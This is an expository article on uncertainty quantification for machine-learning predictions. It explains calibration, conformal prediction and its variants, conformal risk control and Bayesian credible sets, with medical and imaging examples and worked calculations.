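# Uncertainty estimates for machine-learning outputs: what can be guaranteed when data shift or answers are hard to check

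## What an uncertainty statement promises

Uncertainty quantification in machine learning means attaching to a model's output a statement of how far a user should trust it. A model is any rule that takes an input X (a photograph, a blood test, a question) and returns an answer Y. Developers fit the rule to labelled cases, which are inputs whose right answers are known, and then apply it to inputs whose answers are unknown. Several kinds of uncertainty statement exist, with different justifications. Their proponents disagree about which assumptions are reasonable and how much of a guarantee still holds once the data change or right answers become hard to obtain.

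Suppose a program diagnoses skin conditions, as in the main case study of *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). That study has 1,949 test cases, each with up to six photographs, and 419 possible conditions. The dermatologists who labelled the cases did not always agree, but assume for now that each patient has one right diagnosis. If the program's top answer for a patient is eczema, it can attach a probability to that answer, say 70%. It can instead return a prediction set, such as eczema, psoriasis and contact dermatitis, with the claim that sets built this way contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. Or it can answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, with a bound on the error rate among the answers it gives, and leave the other patients to a doctor.

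### Calibration, coverage and error bounds

For questions with two possible answers, coded 0 and 1, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, set out the definitions side by side. A model f outputs calibrated probabilities if

E[Y | f(X) = a] = a, for every value a that f outputs.

Among all the patients who receive the figure 70%, in other words, 70% have the condition. A rule C that returns prediction sets has coverage 1 − α if

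P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate (0.1 for a 90% target). Calibration concerns the frequency of the condition within each group of patients who received the same number. Coverage is a single frequency over everybody.

A method can have either property without the other. Suppose 30% of the lesions examined at a clinic are malignant, the rest are benign, and the target coverage is 90%.

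| What the program does | Calibrated? | 90% coverage? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs "30% malignant" for every lesion; the set holds only the likelier answer, benign | Yes | No (70%) |
| Gives its top answer at least 95% but is right 80% of the time; a threshold fitted on separate labelled cases widens the sets | No | Yes |
| Gives its top answer at least 95% but is right 80% of the time; the set holds only the top answer | No | No (80%) |
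| Outputs "30% malignant" for every lesion; the set always holds both answers | Yes | Yes (100%) |

Gupta and colleagues use the constant output in the table as an extreme case. Predicting the overall base rate for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one patient from another. The last row has both properties and would be of no use to a doctor.

Strong enough calibration also gives coverage. With more than two possible answers, calibration comes in several strengths. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) explains that the weakest concerns only the probability of the top answer, while strong calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match the frequencies. If a model is strongly calibrated, one can form sets with the right coverage by adding answers from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches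 1 − α. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes this as folklore and adds that full calibration is often too strong to hold in practice.

An error bound for a program that sometimes abstains has a different form again. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, write it as

P(top answer is right | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

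and choose the threshold λ so that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled cases. Their procedure starts at the highest confidence level and works down. At each level it computes a cautious upper limit on the error rate among the accepted cases, and it stops before that limit exceeds α. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a procedure of the same kind for deciding which machine-made labels to accept. One can also ask for less, namely that the error rate stay below α on average over possible draws of the labelled cases. The price of the stricter version shows up in an experiment on the ImageNet photograph collection in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026). With 1,000 labelled images, the method with the high-probability guarantee was the most conservative of the three compared, and plain control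 on average was the least.

Coverage over all patients does not determine the accuracy among those whose prediction set holds a single answer. Keeping only these patients and treating the coverage guarantee as a bound on their error rate is therefore a misuse, according to Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), who found it in published work and describe it in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*.

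### Why width matters

Prediction sets can have exactly the right coverage without depending on the input. Anastasios Angelopoulos gave the standard example in the comments under Jessica Hullman's blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, where he described a method that returns every possible answer with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. A report of coverage therefore also needs to give the average number of answers in the set or, for numerical predictions, the width of the interval.

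When there are few possible answers, even a respectable method can meet its coverage guarantee while telling the user little. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two methods that could carry the same 90% guarantee on a benign-or-malignant question. In the first, 80% of patients get a single correct answer, 10% get both answers and 10% get a single wrong one. In the second, 90% get both answers and 10% get a single wrong one. When they took a classifier for seven skin conditions and grouped its answers into benign and malignant, most of its prediction sets contained conditions of both kinds and so gave no guidance on treatment.

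### What is random in a coverage claim

Coverage is a probability, so its meaning depends on what varies. Marginal coverage is an average over new patients, their right answers, and calibration sets. A calibration set is the labelled cases that developers keep out of training and use to set the threshold.

Training-conditional coverage is the coverage across future patients for one fixed calibration set. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this is the quantity that matters to a hospital, because a hospital calibrates once and then uses the result on many patients. Marginal coverage also averages over calibrations the hospital will never carry out. The researchers tested the difference on images of nine types of colon tissue, with a 90% target and calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200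 images. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the ten-image calibration sets led to coverage below 85%.

A short calculation gives almost the same number. The standard conformal rule ranks the calibration cases by nonconformity score, which measures how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. With ten cases, the threshold is the largest score. Coverage drops below 85% when all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which happens with probability 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 0.20.

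At 200 images the shortfall had disappeared. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) calculate in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the standard deviation of coverage falls to 0.013 with 500 independent cases. Kladny and colleagues nonetheless conclude that guarantees for a fixed calibration set become informative only when the set is very large. That seems too pessimistic, because with 200 cases and a 90% target, the bound they quote gives roughly a 98% chance that coverage is at least 85%. Their warning applies fully to calibration sets of a few dozen cases, which may be all that is available for a rare disease.

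Conditional coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains the right answer for a given input, or for inputs from a given group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, with prediction sets that always contain the right answer for A and never for B, so marginal coverage is 90%. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder imbalance in a skin classifier. Overall coverage met its target, but the sets covered the common mole more often than required and every other condition, including melanoma, less often than required. Developers can correct such gaps for a few large groups by calibrating each one separately. No method can guarantee conditional coverage for every individual input with informative sets without further assumptions about the data.

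A finite-sample guarantee holds at a stated number of labelled cases, n. For the standard conformal method, Angelopoulos and Bates give marginal coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) (the upper limit requires a way of breaking ties), so with 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and 90.2%. Such a guarantee can still be uninformative. At the same target with eight calibration cases or fewer, the conformal rule returns every possible answer. An asymptotic guarantee describes only what happens as n grows. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, call a recalibration method asymptotically calibrated if the gap between stated and true probability has a bound that shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the data distribution. A clinic with 500 cases cannot work out from this alone how large its gap is.

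### Exchangeable data and the ways data shift

All of this assumes that the labelled cases are related to the new one in some way. The weakest such assumption in common use is exchangeability. A sequence of cases Z₁, …, Zₙ is exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. The marginal guarantee of conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, while the training-conditional figures above need independent draws.

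Daily temperatures are not exchangeable. Neighbouring days resemble each other, and shuffling the record would destroy the pattern. Exchangeability also fails when a model moves to a new place. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. On test patients from the original dataset four of the five met the target, and the best reached 98.4%. On patients from a different hospital database, coverage for all five was between 20.6% and 24.7%. (The fifth model managed only 80.3% even at home, which the study links to its poorly calibrated probabilities. The conformal guarantee does not require calibrated probabilities, so the luck of the particular calibration and test cases is a likelier explanation.)

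Three kinds of change have names:

- **Covariate shift** is a change in which inputs occur, while the relation of input to answer stays the same. A skin program calibrated mostly on elderly patients moves to a student health centre, and a given photograph and age still imply the same chance of each disease.
- **Label shift** is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Scabies spreads through a city; the rash looks as it always did, but more patients have it.
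- **Conditional shift** is a change in the relation of input to answer. Pathologists adopt a new criterion for melanoma, and a lesion that would have counted as benign last year is malignant this year.

The categories overlap, because label shift can also change the relation of input to answer. If a rash is four times as likely to look a certain way in patients with scabies as in patients without it, that appearance implies a 31% chance of scabies when 10% of patients have it and a 63% chance when 30% do. One can calculate this change from the new disease rate. Other conditional shifts can't be calculated this way, and nobody can detect them without new labels.

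### Noise and lack of knowledge

A wide prediction set or a middling probability can come from noise in the outcome, as when patients with identical photographs have different diseases, or from lack of knowledge about how inputs relate to answers. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

Fair coin flips show the difference between lack of knowledge and noise. With enough flips, one can estimate the probability of heads as closely as one likes, but the next flip is still random. Gupta and colleagues point out that a 90% prediction set for that flip must therefore contain both heads and tails at least 80% of the time, however much data one has.

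Which uncertainty counts as noise depends on the measured features and the model. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring more features can reduce the supposedly irreducible part, as a biopsy would for two diseases that look alike in a photograph. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about richer models, which can learn structure that a simpler model treats as noise.

The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure. That measure comes from splitting the total uncertainty about an answer Y, given data D, in two:

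H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and J is the hidden fact that governs the answers. The first term on the right is noise, the unpredictability that would remain if one knew J. The second is lack of knowledge, the unpredictability that learning J would remove. Suppose that every training case has X = 0, where the answers are coin flips unrelated to J, and that the model must predict the answer at X = 1, where it equals J. All the uncertainty about that answer is then lack of knowledge. One training case at X = 1 would remove it, but even a million more cases at X = 0 would not reduce it.

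Young's example is artificial, but a milder version is common. If a small fraction η of the training cases come from the region in question, more data does help, but the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/η. A program trained almost entirely on light skin is in roughly this position with dark skin, so its developers need more patients with dark skin rather than a larger sample with the same mix.

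### Four approaches

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to choose a threshold for any model's scores, then returns every answer that passes. It guarantees marginal coverage in finite samples, however poor the model is, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases.

Bayesian prediction starts with an explicit probability model and a prior distribution over the model's unknown parts, then updates on the data. Unlike conformal prediction, it gives a probability for the individual case. That probability depends on the model and the prior, and can be badly off if either is wrong.

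A third approach relies on measurement. Developers train several models (an ensemble) and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, or use held-out cases to correct a model's predicted probabilities (recalibration). They then check the results on labelled test data. The user assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases.

Online adjustment widens the prediction sets after a miss and narrows them after a success, so that the long-run share of misses approaches the target. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arise and holds even if an adversary picks them. But the method needs to keep receiving the correct answers after it makes predictions, and because the guarantee covers only the long-run average, misses can still be frequent for a period.

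## Conformal prediction: guarantees from exchangeable data

In *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, Tibshirani (2022) traces the idea behind conformal prediction to conversations between Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik in the 1990s. In *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) call a method valid if its prediction sets contain the right answer as often as promised, and efficient if the sets are usually small. They recommend securing validity under a weak assumption, exchangeability, and only then using stronger beliefs about the data to make the sets small. If those beliefs are wrong, the sets may be larger, but they remain valid as long as the data are exchangeable.

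Emmanuel Candès, Rina Foygel Barber, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and others developed the method further for modern machine learning. Large models are hard to analyse mathematically, so a guarantee that required a theory of their errors would be hard to obtain. Conformal prediction appeals to Angelopoulos and colleagues mainly because it treats such models as black boxes and still gives exact finite-sample statements about them.

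### Split conformal prediction

A developer might try to set the width of an interval from the model's errors on its own training cases. Such intervals are usually too narrow, because the model has already seen those answers and fits them better than it will fit new ones. Split conformal prediction avoids the problem by using a separate calibration set:

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and make no further changes to it.
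2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), for instance 1 minus the probability that the model gives to answer y.
3. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the score of the right answer, Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
4. Sort these scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input x, return every answer that scores no higher than q, so C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

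Suppose the skin program has 99 calibration patients and a 90% target. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the program lists every diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 15%. A patient with 55% for eczema, 25% for psoriasis and 16% for contact dermatitis gets a set of three diagnoses, while a patient with 93% for eczema gets a set containing only eczema.

The proof of coverage needs no knowledge of the model. Take the new patient's score, computed with the right diagnosis, and put it with the other 99. The patients are exchangeable and the model treats them all alike, so the 100 scores are exchangeable too. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the right diagnosis exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means that it is among the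 90 smallest of all 100. This has probability 90/100. In general,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1).

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, which gives the two limits stated earlier, 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The formula uses n + 1 to include the new case. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, so the rule uses the 91st.

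Without random tie-breaking, only the lower limit on coverage is guaranteed. For example, if a score gave every answer the same value, every set would contain every answer and coverage would be 100%.

When α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), k is larger than n, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. For the threshold to be finite, a 95% target therefore requires at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99% target at least 99.

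Data that Shafer and Vovk use for another purpose illustrate the rule at this minimum. In 1900, Emanuel Czuber's students repeatedly drew a ball from an urn holding six, numbered 1 to 6, and put it back after each draw. They recorded how often ball 1 came up in every hundred draws. Shafer and Vovk predict the twentieth count from the first 19 with R. A. Fisher's classical 95% interval, which assumes a normal distribution, and get 9.4 to 23.7. The conformal rule does not need that assumption. The score can be the distance between a count and 100/6, the average expected from such an urn. With 19 counts k is 19, so the threshold is the largest distance, 6.67, which comes from a count of 10. The conformal interval therefore runs from 10 to 23.3. Both intervals contain the whole numbers from 10 to 23, including the actual twentieth count, 16.

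The rank argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable once the model is fixed. The training data need not be exchangeable with them. A skin program trained in another country keeps its guarantee at a local clinic if the clinic calibrates it on its own patients and new patients are exchangeable with those. Developers lose the guarantee if they also use the calibration cases to train the model or choose among models, because those cases then tend to have lower scores than new ones. Weighted versions of the rule can handle some known differences between calibration and new cases.

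The guarantee also applies to only one new case at a time. For m new cases drawn independently from the same distribution, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that all m sets are right with probability at least (1 − α)ᵐ, and that the probability approaches this bound as the calibration set grows. For ten patients and a 90% target, the bound is about 35%. To be 90% sure that all ten sets are right, a doctor needs a target of about 99% for each patient, which requires at least 95 calibration cases.

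For Shafer and Vovk, the percentage describes the procedure before anyone sees the data. At that point, offering 19-to-1 odds on a 95% set would be safe, but seeing the set may give reason to withdraw the offer. If a question has two possible answers, a set that contains both is certainly right, and an empty set is certainly wrong. An empty set can occur when, for example, the threshold admits only answers with a probability of at least 70% and a patient's two possible answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%. Shafer and Vovk still find it useful to know that 95% of predictions will be right, while critics of marginal coverage doubt that this helps with a single case.

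### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The rank argument establishes marginal coverage. For the split method with independent draws, Vovk also worked out the exact distribution of training-conditional coverage.

Let F(s) be the share of future cases whose right answer scores at most s. Once the calibration set has fixed the threshold q, coverage is F(q). If the scores have a continuous distribution, the values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. Coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a known distribution:

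F(q) ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Coverage is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%.

A hospital may want 95% confidence that its own error rate is at most 10%, which it can get by using a higher calibration score as the threshold. If the threshold is the kth smallest of the 99 calibration scores, coverage falls below 90% when 99 − k or fewer of them lie in the top tenth of the score distribution. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of this is 6.1% for k = 94 and 2.5% for k = 95, so the hospital needs the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. Average coverage is then 95/100, so the hospital's prediction sets will be as large as those of a method with a 95% target.

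This extra margin shrinks with more data. With 1,000 calibration cases, the hospital needs about the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest 1,000 cases as a rule of thumb, because coverage will then typically be between 88% and 92%.

The Beta law needs independent draws. Suppose, for example, that the 100 scores are a fixed list in random order. The 99 calibration scores then determine the last one, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 1. Marginal coverage is still 90%, because the last score is among the 90 smallest nine times out of ten.

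### How the score sets the width

Any score gives the same marginal guarantee, but a poor one gives large prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the set is just a random selection of answers, large enough to reach the target coverage.

Tibshirani finds the same pattern in simulations with 200 cases and 2,000 input variables. Five prediction methods, including the lasso and random forests, had coverage of almost exactly 90% across a range of tuning choices. Their intervals were longer on average when their prediction error was higher. An inaccurate method's intervals include many values that rarely occur, so they are longer but not wrong more often.

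For numerical answers, the simplest score is the absolute residual, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. The interval is then f(x) ± q, with the same width for every input. This works well if the model is about equally accurate everywhere. Otherwise the intervals are too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones, though average coverage can still meet the target.

One remedy is to divide the residual by σ(x), an estimate of its typical size at x, which gives the interval f(x) ± q·σ(x). In an example from Tibshirani, this reduced the average interval length from 1.247 to 1.105 while coverage stayed at about 90%. But σ(x) is hard to estimate well, because a flexible model's residuals on its training data are small and are a poor guide to the size of its errors on new cases.

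Conformalised quantile regression avoids residuals altogether. The developer trains a model to predict two quantiles of the answer for each input, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. Let these predictions be l(x) and u(x). The score is

s(x, y) = max{l(x) − y, y − u(x)},

which is the distance from y to the nearer end of the interval, with a minus sign if y lies inside. The rule picks q as before and returns [l(x) − q, u(x) + q]. When the model's own intervals are too narrow, q is positive and widens them all. When they are too wide, q is negative and narrows them.

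Suppose the model predicts hospital stays of 2 to 5 days for one patient and 4 to 20 days for another. If the correction q is 1.5 days, the intervals become 0.5 to 6.5 days and 2.5 to 21.5 days. Intervals based on absolute residuals would have had the same width for both patients. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer quantile regression to scaling by a standard deviation, because it estimates the quantities needed to build an interval. But q is the same for every patient, so it cannot correct both intervals that are too narrow for one kind of patient and intervals that are too wide for another.

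Questions with a fixed list of answers involve a similar choice. The score used above, 1 minus the probability of the answer, gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. An alternative score adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely answer down to the right one. Its sets are usually larger but adapt better to the difficulty of the case. The probability density that a Bayesian model gives to each answer can also be used as a score. If the model is right, the resulting sets are the smallest possible on average.

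### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction, the older method, uses every labelled case for both training and calibration, which the split method cannot do. Given a new input x, it tests each possible answer y in turn. It adds (x, y) to the n labelled cases as if y were right, trains a model on all n + 1 cases, and computes their scores. It keeps y if the score of (x, y) is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other n scores.

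Coverage depends only on what happens when the candidate is the right answer. The n + 1 cases are then exchangeable, and a training procedure that ignores their order treats them all alike, so the rank argument still applies. Because nobody knows in advance which candidate is right, the method has to train a model for each one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so every new photograph requires training 1,000 models. When answers are numerical, there are infinitely many candidates, although shortcuts exist for some models.

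Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani propose the jackknife+ as a compromise. It trains n models, each omitting a different one of the n labelled cases, and uses the errors on the omitted cases to build an interval. Its finite-sample coverage guarantee is weaker, at 1 − 2α.

In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) made full conformal prediction fast enough for ImageNet. They estimate that training the classifier by gradient descent, the usual method, would take about 500 seconds per photograph. Instead, they fitted only a linear classifier to image features from CLIP, a model already trained to match images with text. A formula updates this classifier for each candidate label without retraining it from scratch, which cuts the time to about 0.33 seconds per photograph.

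A preliminary conformal step compares the photograph with the class names and rules out unlikely classes, such as "toaster" for a picture of a husky. This cuts the time to about 30 milliseconds. The combined error rate is at most the sum of the two steps' rates, so with a 0.5% error rate for the preliminary step and an overall target of 10%, the full conformal step uses a 9.5% error rate.

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu compared the methods on 11 image collections, with an average of 16 labelled images per class. At a 90% target, their method gave a single answer for 68% of images, against 64% for the split method. Its median set was slightly smaller (1.9 classes against 2.1), but its mean set was slightly larger (2.3 against 2.2) because it gave larger sets for difficult images. Its coverage also varied less between calibration sets. These gains are modest and matter most where labels are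 scarce.

The fast formula computes one stabilising term from the labelled images alone. Training therefore treats the new image slightly differently from the others, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu found negligible differences between the fast formula and exact versions, but coverage fell slightly below target with only four labelled images per class.

No theorem guarantees the steadier coverage either. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that full conformal prediction has no general training-conditional guarantee. They construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the labelled data lead to sets that never contain the right answer. Nobody would use such a contrived score, but its existence means that users of full conformal prediction have to rely on experiments, whereas users of the split method have the Beta law.

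### Errors other than a miss

For some tasks, scoring each output as right or wrong is too crude. An example is a program that marks the pixels of a polyp in an image of the gut. If missing a single pixel counted as an error, the program would have to mark most of the image to be safe. A doctor would care more about the share of the polyp that it misses.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the split method to losses of this kind. A setting λ controls how cautious the program is, and a larger λ means marking more pixels. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i and R̂(λ) the average loss over all n cases. The loss must never exceed some number B, must never increase as λ grows, and must be at most α at the most cautious setting. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

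(n/(n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and it guarantees that the expected loss on a new exchangeable case is at most α.

The term B/(n + 1) comes from setting the new case's loss to B, the largest possible loss. If the new case's loss at every λ were known, we could choose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss at that λ would also be at most α. The actual rule uses B in place of the unknown loss, so it never chooses a smaller λ than this. A larger λ cannot increase the loss, so the bound still holds.

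If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss can be at most 9/99, or nine misses, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

In a test on polyp images, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 781 others, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average share of missed pixels was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. This kind of guarantee limits only the average loss, so the program could meet the target by finding 90% of every polyp, or by finding nine out of every ten polyps completely and missing the tenth.

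The guarantee requires that more caution never increase the loss. The share of marked pixels that are not part of a polyp violates this condition, because it can rise or fall as the program marks more. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some such losses the rule can fail almost completely, with an expected loss close to the maximum B. A safe fix is to replace the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this is useful only if the original loss nearly satisfies the condition.

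*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develop finite-sample guarantees without the condition. In one application, the latter corrects a model's predictions for several groups of people at once and bounds the gap between the average prediction and the average answer in each group. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(n + 1) and is looser for rarer groups. For losses that do satisfy the condition, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves on any valid rule, including the standard one. The improvement is probably small with large calibration sets, because the standard rule's expected loss is within 2B/(n + 1) of the target when the losses are independent, non-negative and change smoothly enough with λ.

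### Guarantees for most calibration sets

For losses of the same type, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) provides the stricter kind of guarantee described earlier for abstention. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the expected loss on future cases is at most α. The method computes an upper confidence limit for the expected loss at each λ, then chooses the smallest λ for which the limit is below α at that setting and at every more cautious one. It requires independent draws.

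How strict the procedure is depends on the confidence limit. For a loss that is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the binomial distribution gives an exact limit, which again leads to the Beta law. For other losses between 0 and 1, a simple choice is Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average calibration loss. The table gives the largest number of misses that each rule allows on the calibration set when the target error rate is 10%.

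| Guarantee | 99 calibration cases | 1,000 calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error at most 10% on average over calibration sets | 9 misses | 99 misses |
| Error at most 10% for 95% of calibration sets, exact limit | 4 misses | 84 misses |
| Error at most 10% for 95% of calibration sets, Hoeffding limit | None suffices | 61 misses |

With 99 cases, the Hoeffding limit is above 10% even if the program makes no mistakes, so sharper inequalities are worth using.

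*Learn then Test* (2021) drops the condition that more caution never increases the loss. It treats the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. For each λ on a list, the null hypothesis is that the expected loss R(λ) exceeds α. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value

p(λ) = exp(−2n(α − R̂(λ))²) if R̂(λ) < α, and 1 otherwise.

A small p-value is evidence that the setting is safe. When many settings are tested, an unsafe one is likely to pass by luck, so the method corrects for the number of tests. This keeps the probability of accepting even one unsafe setting below δ. The user can pick any accepted setting, such as the one with the smallest sets.

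The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of settings, which can make each test too strict. With 1,000 settings, 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.05, a setting passes only if its average calibration loss is at most 3.0%. If the developer fixes the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first failure, each test can use all of δ, and the limit rises to 6.1%. The abstention procedure described earlier works this way, starting from the highest confidence level. The order matters because an early failure ends the search before it reaches any better settings.

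Because the tests do not depend on how the settings relate to one another, λ can be a combination of several thresholds. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes the procedure for this case. Angelopoulos and Bates use two thresholds in a classifier that rejects unfamiliar images and returns a prediction set for the rest. They want it to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and reach 90% coverage on the images it accepts. They compute a p-value for each requirement at each pair of thresholds, and a pair passes if the larger p-value is small enough.

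## Bayesian prediction: uncertainty from a stated model

The percentage in a conformal guarantee is an average over many calibration sets and new cases, whereas a Bayesian probability applies to one case, given what one knows about it. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, illustrate the difference by quoting the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined an astronaut leaving for Mars. The astronaut would rather know the probability that this spacecraft will last than have 95% confidence about the average life of an imaginary population of similar ones.

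Because such a probability expresses a state of knowledge, it also applies to claims about one-off cases, such as whether a particular painting is a forgery. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) starts from Bruno de Finetti's account, which treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 70% regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. A person who pays 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for a ticket on no rain loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Prices that obey the rules of probability rule out such sure losses.

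De Finetti also connected this view with exchangeability. If someone considers an infinite sequence of cases exchangeable, their probabilities must be the same as if an unknown distribution were drawn at random and each case were then drawn independently from it. Bayesian and conformal prediction can therefore both start from exchangeability, but the Bayesian also assigns probabilities to the possible distributions before seeing the data.

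### From a prior to a prediction

A Bayesian model has two parts. The likelihood f_θ(y | x) is the probability of answer y for input x if the unknown parameters have the value θ. The prior π(θ) states how plausible each θ is before seeing the data. After n labelled cases, which together make up the data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

π(θ | D) ∝ π(θ) f_θ(y₁ | x₁) ⋯ f_θ(yₙ | xₙ).

If θ were known, the old cases would add nothing to the prediction of a new answer, which would simply follow f_θ(y | x). Since θ is unknown, one averages over its possible values, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

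p(y | x, D) = ∫ f_θ(y | x) π(θ | D) dθ.

A 90% credible set is any set of answers that has a probability of 90% under this distribution.

Suppose each thermometer a clinic buys has a constant error θ, and these errors are normally distributed across thermometers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in tenths of a degree. Each reading adds independent normal noise, also with standard deviation 1. A technician checks one thermometer three times against a reference and finds errors of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0. After n readings with errors y₁, …, yₙ, the posterior for θ is normal with mean (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1), so here the mean is 1.0 and the variance is 0.25. (A prior is called conjugate if the posterior has the same form, which avoids numerical integration.) The next reading adds noise with variance 1, so the predictive variance of its error is 1.25 and the 90% interval runs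 from −0.8 to 2.8.

The plain average of the three errors is 1.33, and the prior pulls the estimate towards zero because large errors are rare. With only three cases and a 90% target, the conformal rule would return every possible value. The Bayesian interval is still informative because it uses the model's assumptions as well as the data.

### When credible sets have the stated coverage

Suppose that nature really does draw θ from the prior and the data from the likelihood. The posterior predictive distribution is then the actual distribution of the new answer given the data, so a 90% credible set contains the right answer with probability 90% for every data set and every input. Averaging over data sets gives

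P(Y ∈ C(X, D)) = E[P(Y ∈ C(X, D) | X, D)] = 1 − α.

This is more than conformal prediction offers, because it holds for the data in hand and the input in question. But *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not necessarily at each value of the unknown θ. In the thermometer example, three checks give a 90% interval that covers the next reading 91% of the time for a thermometer with no constant error, but only 83% for one with θ = 3. Such thermometers are rare enough that the average is still exactly 90%. After 30 checks, coverage at θ = 3 rises to 90%.

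A wrong likelihood can do more lasting damage. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 but the model assumes 1, coverage is 60% after three checks and 59% after a thousand. The extra checks make the estimate of θ more precise, but the assumed noise level stays wrong because the model treats it as known.

Estimating the noise from the data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, Fong and Holmes (2021) simulated five groups with ten training cases each and fitted a model that estimated one noise level for all groups. The true standard deviations ranged from 0.28 to 2.30. With an 80% target, coverage was 52% in the noisiest group and 100% in the least noisy. Overall coverage was 83%, so checking only overall coverage would have missed the fault.

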